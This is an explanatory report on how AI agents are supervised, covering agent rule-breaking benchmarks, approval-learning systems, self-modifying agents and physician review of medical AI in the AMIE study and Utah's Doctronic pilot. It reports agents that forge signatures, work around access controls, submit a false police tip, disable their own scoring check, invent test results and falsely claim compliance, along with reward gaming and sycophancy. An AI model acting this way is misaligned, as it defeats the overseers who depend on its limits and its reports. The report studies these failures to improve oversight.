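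In one run, a university procedure required two signatures before a research grant could be paid, and the payment had only one. The agent, running Gemma 4 12B, first tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, but the tool rejected the attempt. It then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature, as it should have. After the second automatic reminder, it used an exception in the procedure, despite noting that the exception was meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the same rule in the instruction, the same model followed it through all six reminders.

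The gap between the two positions probably arises because models give more weight to a user's instructions than to text they find while working. Developers have good reason to train this preference, because it also protects against prompt injection. Compaction could explain a little of the gap, because this harness always keeps the user's first message, including any rule in it.

In half of the 439 cases where a model broke a rule only under pressure, it did so before any reminder, when the only pressure was the opening instruction to keep going. A developer who adds such an instruction to make an agent more diligent may therefore also make it less likely to stop. Lee and colleagues connect this with an OpenAI incident report from August 2026, in which agents trained to persist rarely gave up on tasks they could not solve and increasingly used methods that were not allowed.

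The agents' final reports did not reliably disclose their violations. A language model examined 178 violations and found that the report falsely claimed compliance in 60 cases and described the action without calling it a violation in 49. The report admitted the violation, with or without an excuse, in 67 cases and omitted it in two. Models that broke more rules tended to admit fewer of their violations. These results are not evidence for or against OpenAI's confession method, because the agents were writing ordinary reports to a user who wanted the job done.

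The scenarios make a conflict unavoidable, so 43.6% is not the rate at which agents break rules in everyday work. Lee and colleagues also tested only one harness and no proprietary models such as Claude or GPT-6.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude, a proprietary model, took on real websites during tests and everyday work inside the company. Some of the sites were run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction, such as an access control on data or a limit on its own tools, instead of stopping. In other cases, it submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone.

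The Associated Press article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes two of the cases involving forms. In one, the model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. In the other, it was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent the police a false tip about a murder.

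Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and informed every agency involved. The cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they are the ones the company found and not a sample of all Claude's work. They do show that working around obstacles is not limited to small open models or to scenarios designed to provoke it. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company responded with a limit outside the model, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

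### What an agent's own checks are good for

The evidence for self-monitoring is strongest when the agent gets a result from outside, such as a failed test. Even then, the harness should run the test and keep the record, because some of the agents in the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected invented their test results. Many tasks, such as deciding whether to send an email, have no such test.

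A search for bugs is worth running as a filter before a person reviews the work, since it finds some faults that an ordinary second look misses. It is not accurate enough for deciding which work needs no review. Kaddour and colleagues suggest sending a task to a person when the estimates made before and after it disagree, but they have not tested how well this works.

When an agent asks about a vague request or admits a violation, a person learns something with little effort. If the agent does neither, the person learns almost nothing, because an agent stays silent both when its work is good and when it is confident in a mistake.

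Better self-knowledge would not have prevented the violations in *Unfinished-Bench*, because the agents had already read the rule and usually written it down. The tools needed to block the violations instead. The university's payment system could have checked whether a bank had really returned the payment before accepting the exception. That check would have worked equally well with the model that broke 1% of the rules and the one that broke 90%.

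## Agents that learn from the people who supervise them

An agent that can't judge its own work reliably may still learn from a person who can. "Adaptation" covers three ways to do this, which differ in how long a correction lasts and whom it affects. One example of a correction is the bookkeeper's remark that the firm always pays a certain supplier at the end of the month.

- The agent can use the remark for the rest of the task, much as Reflexion keeps its critiques in the prompt. The lesson disappears when the task ends.
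- The software can store the remark as a rule or note and apply it to later tasks. It may then affect this firm's payments for years, but somebody can look it up and delete it.
- The developer can retrain the model on many such remarks, or let the agent rewrite its own code. Retraining carries the lesson to every customer, and nobody can find and delete a single remark inside a model.

### How Hedwig learns when to ask

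In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a coding agent that uses a developer's decisions to learn when it should ask for input. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. Fixed settings handle such preferences badly because the preferences change with the task and with the developer's trust in the agent.

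Hedwig runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and turns feedback into guidelines as follows:

1. It records approvals, refusals, corrections, changes to plans, how carefully the developer reviews each change, and whether the tests pass.
2. When the developer types a rule, Hedwig classifies it and shows its interpretation for confirmation. A ban on writing to the folder with the live configuration becomes a hard constraint, which the software enforces. A request to reuse existing code becomes guidance.
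3. It stores guidance and corrections as short notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt in later tasks.
4. Separately, a small classifier learns from the approvals and refusals. The model never sees its scores.
5. When the agent proposes an action, Hedwig checks the hard constraints first and then the classifier's score. In the demonstration, actions above 0.90 ran silently, actions between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a list for later inspection, and actions below 0.20 made the agent stop and ask.

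The classifier uses logistic regression, which in its standard form estimates the chance p that the developer will approve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

Each x is a feature of the action, such as the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Each w is a weight. After every decision, the usual update is:

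wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(y − p)xᵢ

Here y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and η is a small step size. Surprising decisions change the weights most. For example, three refusals on one file lead to more scrutiny of similar changes, while five approvals on another reduce scrutiny of that file in later sessions. A developer can also withdraw trust from one topic without erasing the rest of what Hedwig has learned.

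The middle band is wide. If the score really is the chance of approval, an action scored 0.25 goes ahead even though the developer would refuse it three times out of four. The list helps afterwards, but only with actions the developer can undo.

### What the evaluation measured

Shukla and colleagues invented two developers. The cautious one refused changes to a program's public interface, data structures or configuration, and the permissive one approved 19 of 20 changes. They trained the classifier on 20 decisions per developer, replaying each decision three times. They then had Hedwig add a feature to a small program and extend it, which took 11 edits. Claude Code did the same work with the developers' preferences as written instructions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which edits each developer would have wanted to approve before they were made.

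| Simulated developer | System | Check-ins | Required check-ins made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Cautious | Claude Code with instructions | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Cautious | Claude Code without instructions | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None required |
| Permissive | Claude Code with instructions | 0 | None required |

Claude Code did not submit two changes for approval, although its instructions required it to. Hedwig caught both because its classifier runs outside the model, so the model can't bypass it. But Hedwig also checked in unnecessarily twice with the cautious developer and four times with the permissive one.

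This is weak evidence about learning, because each result comes from a single run and no real developer took part. The count also leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which would have stopped every edit in manual mode.

Two of the learned weights are worrying. The cautious developer refused risky types of change, but the weight on them moved towards automatic approval, by the paper's definition of the sign. Either the paper has the sign wrong or a few decisions pushed the weight the wrong way. In the demonstration, the largest shift was towards trusting the model's own confidence, which Kaddour and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether its work was right.

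### Predicting what a user would share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a person would let an agent use a piece of personal data, such as a passport number for a flight booking. They asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 permission questions with "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

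The predictor combines two methods. A language model reads the person's earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy. A second system recommends decisions based on those of people who chose similarly, as a streaming service does with films.

The predictor got 85.1% of decisions right. People had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so a program that always answered "allow" would have scored 69%. The predictor scored 66.9% with no past decisions from the person and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier tasks, so nearly all of its value comes from the person's own history.

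Overall, the predictor would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. When it answered only the 25.9% of requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%. Out of 100 requests, it would then decide about 26, get one or two wrong, and leave 74 to the user. This would save the user a modest amount of work, but it would be much safer than letting the predictor decide every request. Wu and colleagues also recommend passing uncertain cases to the user.

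Accuracy here measures how often predictions match people's choices, and people often chose badly. When participants mistakenly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time, so an agent that predicted their choices perfectly would share it just as often.

### Forty approvals on a tired evening

Suppose the invoice agent asks the bookkeeper for approval before each email to a supplier. The bookkeeper reads the first few requests, gets tired and approves the rest without looking. After forty approvals, a learning system estimates overnight how likely the bookkeeper is to approve the next request. A common formula for k approvals in n requests is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which here gives 41/42, or about 98%. If the system stops asking once the estimate reaches 90%, the forty-first email goes out without a prompt. That email tells one supplier what a competitor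 charges, and the bookkeeper would have refused it.

More data of the same kind would not help. Let a be the share of requests that a person reads, and r the share they approve among those. If they approve everything they don't read, then:

approval rate = (1 − a) + a·r

Someone who reads every request and refuses 5% has an approval rate of 95%. Someone who reads only one request in ten, refuses half of those and approves everything else has the same rate, but would refuse half of all requests if they read them all.

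One of Hedwig's rules is open to this mistake. When a developer has approved at least 90% of past actions, Hedwig infers that they want fewer check-ins and skips its review of low-risk plans. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of prompts, so a typical user would probably meet that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig still keeps its checks on security-sensitive files and other high-risk changes.

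The error also tends to persist. Once the system stops asking, the bookkeeper has no requests to refuse, so the system gets no new evidence to correct its estimate unless somebody notices a bad email afterwards.

Approvals do contain some information about trust. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% of respondents said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. But one interviewee gave repetition as the reason for paying less attention: "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". Someone who trusts the agent and someone who has stopped caring would both click "allow", so a system that records only clicks can't distinguish them.

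### Keeping a learned permission narrow

The most useful remedy is to separate approval of one action from approval of a type of action. Codex and GitHub's Copilot already distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. Wu and colleagues trained their predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, so "yes, but ask me next time" did not count as a standing preference. Under that rule, the bookkeeper's forty approvals would have permitted only those forty emails. However, the system learns more slowly because it has to wait for people to state a lasting choice.

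A standing permission can also be too broad. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests rules that depend on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. For example, the bookkeeper could allow payment reminders to known suppliers without also allowing emails about prices.

Another remedy is to show people what the system has learned. Hedwig asks developers to confirm the rules they type, but its classifier changes after every decision, and developers have to run a command to see the result. A plain sentence such as "I will now email any supplier without asking" would be easier to judge than a list of weights. The best time to show it is the next morning, when the bookkeeper is rested enough to read it.

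Old permissions should also lapse. Shukla and colleagues propose gradually giving older decisions less weight. An expiry date would be stricter and easier to understand, because the permission would end after, say, 30 days. Neither method would have stopped the forty-first email, which went out the next day. Both are better suited to preferences that change over months.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

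The Darwin Gödel Machine learns from test scores instead of a supervisor's decisions, and it changes its own program. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests:

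1. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run shell commands and edit files.
2. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts programming tasks, ten at first and more if it does well.
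5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when its score is lower than its parent's.

Keeping weaker agents helped, because scores dropped twice along the line that led to the best agent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, never changed. The gains came from better editing tools and from methods such as trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt. The improved code also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of tasks with it and 19.0% with the original code.

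Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports an experiment in which an agent achieved a perfect score by disabling the check that produced the score. The researchers discovered this because the archive records every change to the code.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues had also run every agent in a sandbox with time limits and restricted network access, let it change only its own code, and given it no control over which agents were chosen as parents. These limits contain damage but do not ensure that an agent's score reflects its real performance. They suggest adding a part that the agent can't modify, which could evaluate the rest of the agent and halt it.

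### What later self-modifying agents changed

Later systems let agents rewrite more of themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one that changes its own tools while it works on a task. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let the agent edit the procedure that proposes improvements. This worked for programming, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, but in the main experiments the agent still could not change the evaluation.

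*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that a fixed test encourages agents to exploit it, so it lets the evaluators evolve too. A new evaluator must first do well when checked against correct answers that no evaluator controls. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) kept its agents in containers without network access and calls for a new safety review before anyone gives such agents access to live systems.

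A change can also be safe when the system tests it and become unsafe later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks permission before every action. To save money, an edit makes it store the answer and check again only when its access token changes version. The edited program passes every test. Later, the service makes permission depend on a second person's grant. When that person withdraws the grant, the token's version stays the same, so the program keeps acting on the stored answer.

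The researchers tested such changes in 48 runs that used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. In 22 of them, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old score, even though the archive contained a correct program. When the researchers rescored the archive under the new conditions, no run ended with a program that was unsafe on the original tests, but three ended with one that was unsafe on separately written tests.

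A person's stored approval can become outdated in the same way, so software should recheck it when the conditions behind it change, even if it isn't due to expire for weeks.

### When careless approvals become training data

A mistake in a stored preference affects one person's agent, but retraining a model on the same mistake could spread it to everyone who uses the model. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this could happen. People who supervise agents for long periods lose attention and, over time, some of the skills they need for the job. They start to approve plans because the explanations read well. If developers count these approvals as successes and train on them, the model learns to produce whatever people approve quickly, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. These are harder to scrutinise, so people review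 the next round even less carefully.

This can happen without any developer intending it, because approvals are easier to count than careful reviews. OpenAI already used approvals as a standard when it tested Auto-review, although that was an evaluation, not training.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and there is evidence for only parts of it. Anthropic's experiment supports the first part, that attention falls, because testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

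Companies also train agents on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor releases a retrained version every five hours, and one round of this work reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Daily Dose of DS reports that Cursor corrected both behaviors by changing the rewards.

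Cursor's experience shows that an agent in commercial use can learn to score well on the measure used to train it instead of serving the user. It does not show that tired users caused this, and the agent's unnecessary questions are the opposite of the smooth, quick approvals that Mitchell and colleagues expect.

A case from ChatGPT is closer to their argument, though it involves conversation rather than agents. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that an update released on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more eager to please, and that the company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's early assessment, reproduced in Willison (2025), was that the new reward and other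 changes together weakened the main reward signal, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

Researchers have not yet trained an agent on careless approvals and tested whether people then catch fewer of its mistakes. They could train two copies of a model, one on approvals from the start of long sessions and one on approvals from the end, and compare how many of each copy's mistakes fresh reviewers catch.

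Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. Developers could plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. They could also track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether review times fail to rise when the work gets more complex. They could then leave approvals out of the training data if they come from periods when these checks suggest poor reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff, and that people who know their review time counts may simply wait longer before they click.

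## Medical agents: a physician signs every plan, or only the first ones

Mitchell and colleagues worry about people who approve an agent's work without reading it. Human approval should have its best chance of working in medicine, because the person who approves is usually a licensed physician who knows the subject and is accountable for the result.

In an experiment by Google, an AI system interviews patients, and a physician approves every diagnosis and plan before the patient sees it. In Utah, a company's AI system renews prescriptions. Physicians check every renewal at first, but the state plans to drop that check once the system has built up a good record.

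### An interview without advice

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's research system for medical conversations. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a version called guardrailed AMIE, which interviews patients by text but may not give individual medical advice. They count as advice any diagnosis, and any recommendation of treatment, tests or changes in habits, that is tailored to the patient. A consultation passes through four parts:

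1. The interviewer asks about the complaint, medical history and medicines. Once it has a first list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart. It then summarises what it has heard, lets the patient correct the summary, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
2. A second model screens each of the interviewer's replies before the patient sees it. If it finds medical advice, it revises the reply, with at most three attempts so that the patient doesn't wait too long.
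3. The note writer turns the conversation into a standard medical note, which covers what the patient reported, what anyone measured, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message that tells the patient the diagnosis and next steps.
4. The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message on one screen. They can edit the note and the message, and then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

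The interviewer's instructions already forbid advice, but a model trained to be helpful may still give a diagnosis when a worried patient asks for one, so Vedadi and colleagues added the screening model. In one test conversation, the patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, and AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

The screening model can misclassify a sentence, as the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex sometimes misclassify a command. The physician's approval is a firmer limit because the patient receives the diagnosis and plan only if the physician sends them.

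The physician can also do the review hours later. But with Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan, a doctor has to rate every reply within 15 minutes, so the service can take only as many patients as its doctors can monitor.

### Sixty acted consultations

The researchers tested guardrailed AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians. The other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. Like AMIE, both groups could not give advice and had to write the same kind of note and message.

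Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases without knowing whether AMIE or a person had done the interview. They may sometimes have guessed which, because AMIE's notes were much longer. Finally, 19 independent physicians rated the results.

| Measure | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
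| Important warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Expected next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

A language model scored the diagnoses and next steps against an answer key.

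AMIE kept to the ban on advice in 54 of its 60 consultations. In the other six, the rater found possible advice but no definite advice. In one of these, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The early-career physicians gave definite advice in 15% of their consultations, and the other group did in 5%. One physician, for example, told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that they would order blood work, before the reviewing physician had agreed to it.

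Only one rater judged each consultation, and people often disagree about what counts as advice. When three raters labelled older conversations, they agreed on 80% of the turns. AMIE's 90% is therefore approximate, and we should treat AMIE as tied with the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

AMIE's plans were better than the clinicians', but they contained fewer than 40% of the steps in the answer key, so the reviewing physicians still had plenty to add.

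### What the physicians' edits changed

The reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit half of AMIE's plans. They often added tests, sent the patient to more urgent care or cut long passages. The independent raters judged that the physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The edits improved the advice on follow-up but made the choice of tests worse. The raters also thought 43.3% of the messages to patients had not received appropriate edits.

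The same reviewers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a better first draft contains more correct answers that a reviewer could change to wrong ones. The same applies to agents that review their own answers.

Vedadi and colleagues offer other explanations. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they may have edited for purposes the raters did not consider, such as billing. The reviewers also consistently corrected details AMIE had invented, a benefit the diagnosis scores may not capture. So the experiment shows that a physician who takes the task seriously and edits freely can leave a good diagnosis no better than before, but it doesn't show that the physician's review is useless.

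Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for a whole text consultation in an earlier study. The figure is approximate because it comes from comparing two experiments. In interviews afterwards, reviewers said the work took considerable effort, and AMIE's long notes took slightly longer to check than those written by people.

### What actors cannot show

Actors follow a script and give the same account each time, while real patients may forget a medicine, conceal how much they drink or arrive with three complaints at once. Actors also don't get better or worse, so the experiment measures whether physicians liked a plan but can't show whether it helped anyone.

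The study also provides little evidence about how reviewers behave over time. The 60 scenarios produced 180 consultations, so the 20 physicians handled an average of nine each if every consultation had one reviewer. A physician who approves AMIE's messages all day might read the hundredth much less carefully than the first, especially if 93% of them are acceptable.

The comparison with clinicians probably favours AMIE, because the clinicians had to interview by text and withhold their conclusions, which physicians rarely do, and they had no training for it. The researchers, all employees of Google's parent company, warn against treating the results as a measure of how these professions perform in practice, and call for clinical validation with real patients.

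### Utah's terms

Doctronic, a New York company, sells video visits with physicians and offers a free AI health assistant. In January 2026, Utah announced that the company's AI would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. State and federal laws don't allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

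The main terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
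3. The AI asks whether the medicine still works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict, or the case is complex or raises a safety concern, it passes the request to a physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

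The AI is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose. The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and all injections.

Physicians' review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
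| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases passed to physicians |

The counts cover all drugs together, so Doctronic does not have to reach 250 patients for each drug or type of drug. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but not what score it needs to move to the next phase. Utah can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

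Liability falls mainly on Doctronic, which is responsible for monitoring its system, has to cover claims against the state offices involved, and gets no protection from lawsuits by patients. The state will not discipline the physician whose name appears on a renewal if they relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. With guardrailed AMIE, by contrast, the physician who approves a plan remains accountable for it.

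Doctronic's terms of service, however, initially stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the state's medical board, lists updated terms on liability among the changes to the pilot.

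### The first results

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public reported a serious safety incident in the system's first three months or so. Where physicians disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk to the patient as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

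Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations.
- When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.
- The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these decisions and called the other 31% too cautious.

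The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had doubts about, so the second review could only raise the figure. If asked, a second physician would probably have objected to some of the renewals that the first accepted. Even with this generous method, neither physician was satisfied with about 3% of the renewals that the AI recommended, at least with the information it had collected.

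Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. According to the slides for the medical board, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and an independent evaluation has begun. Without that evaluation, nobody can tell whether a 91% agreement rate comes from good recommendations or lenient reviewers.

Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that the pilot lets an AI approve some prescription renewals without a physician's signature. About seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one, and a physician was approving each renewal. Fierce Healthcare writes that only 10% of cases will be checked in phase two. That contradicts both the signed agreement and an April 2026 letter in which state officials described phase two as a review soon after each prescription. The agreement lets the office change such terms in writing.

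The agreement was due to expire in October 2026 unless Utah granted the one extension it permits, of up to 12 months.

### What 250 clean cases prove

Suppose that physicians review 250 cases and find no serious error. The system's true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely makes serious errors will often get through 250 cases without one. If p is the chance of a serious error in each case, the chance of none in n cases is:

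(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n it is close to 3/n, so for 250 cases it is about 1.2%. Finding no serious errors in 250 cases is therefore compatible with a rate of 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, physicians would need to review about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error.

In Utah, even 1.2% would be too optimistic, for four reasons.

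The dangerous error is a renewal that should not have happened, but the 250 patients include those whose requests the AI declines. If the AI recommends renewal for 72% of the 250, phase one covers about 180 renewals, and the bound on the rate of such errors is 1.7%.

The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound for 250 cases doubles to 2.4%. Reviewers may miss more as they come to trust the system, a tendency known as automation bias.

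With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients average little more than one per drug. If ten of them take a certain blood thinner, ten renewals without an error leave an upper bound of about 26% on the error rate for that drug, and a good record with allergy tablets doesn't lower it.

Finally, a system's record applies to the version that produced it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had declined too cautiously. His co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add new medicines once the system has proved safe. Both plans are reasonable, but a tuned system would approve borderline requests that the earlier version passed to physicians, so the earlier record would provide little evidence about those cases.

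Phase two provides much more evidence than phase one. Another 1,000 clean cases would lower the bound to 0.24%, with the same reservations. In this phase, physicians review renewals after the AI has issued them, so a patient could take the wrong medicine before anyone notices. If the review is prompt, most of the supply would usually still be unused.

Phase three is less likely to catch errors. If the system makes 1,000 renewals a month and five contain a serious error, a random 5% sample has a 23% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10% sample has a 41% chance. Sampling would probably reveal a sudden, large deterioration within a month, but a small one could go unnoticed for much longer.

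### The case for ending review

Requiring a physician for every renewal can also harm patients, because those who can't get a renewal may stop taking a medicine they need. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take medicines as prescribed, and another that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Pavelle attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulties in getting the prescription. An AI that needs a physician's approval for every renewal can still collect the information faster, but the patient has to wait for the physician.

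According to the same memo, physicians covering for colleagues often work through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at recent test results. In an emergency, Utah already lets pharmacists supply up to 30 days of many medicines, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Doctronic's AI should therefore be compared with these practices, not with an ideal physician who has a complete record and plenty of time.

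The AMIE experiment gives this argument some support. If experienced physicians rarely improve a good system's diagnoses, their time might be better spent on patients the system can't help. A renewal is also a simpler decision than a diagnosis, and the 90-day limit restricts how long a mistake can go unchecked.

The state says on its status page that it does not yet have robust evidence that patients benefit, because it scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

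### The case against

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the programme only after the system went live. Eleven members, most of them physicians, argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without such a decision can stay on an unsuitable treatment for years. They recommended suspending the programme immediately.

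State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They pointed out that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, a physician was still checking every renewal, and later phases depended on consistent safety in the earlier ones. They also invited the board to examine the data, and the two sides have since formed a joint working group.

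This reply addresses the worry about patients in phase one but not the worry about phase three. In a joint letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged the current reviews but objected to any proposal that would let an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time. In the College's view, a good record in phase one would not settle the matter, because a physician handling a refill request may discover that the patient's disease has worsened.

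The AI also has less information than a physician with the patient's full record. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but not kidney function, blood pressure or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. The state's memo concedes that missing information matters most in chronic illness, the condition Doctronic treats. It still recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and ask those who decline why. The office argues that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, whom the pilot is most likely to help.

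The memo justifies this partly by saying that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with its own proposals. It proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it calls for current laboratory results on file, questions about bleeding before every refill, and a physician's visit after about 90 days. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The slides for the medical board report that the state has removed one unnamed drug and clarified the process for certain others.

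Prior review can catch individual errors, and it also gave Utah time to make these changes. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised the concerns about these medicines while a physician was still checking each renewal, before the AI began to renew them alone. Once prior review ends, a similar gap might be discovered only through a monthly sample, a complaint or an injured patient.

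Utah could end prior review separately for each type of drug, after enough clean cases with that type, and restore it whenever Doctronic changes the system. Rarely used medicines would reach phase three later, but a long record with antihistamines could end prior review for antihistamines without also ending it for blood thinners. Doctronic could also slip cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, to measure how many serious errors its physicians notice.

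### First prescriptions

Utah has since extended the approach, approving three more pilots in October 2026 for acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These could also eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the expansion involves outside evaluators, which should make the results easier to trust than reviews by a company's own physicians.

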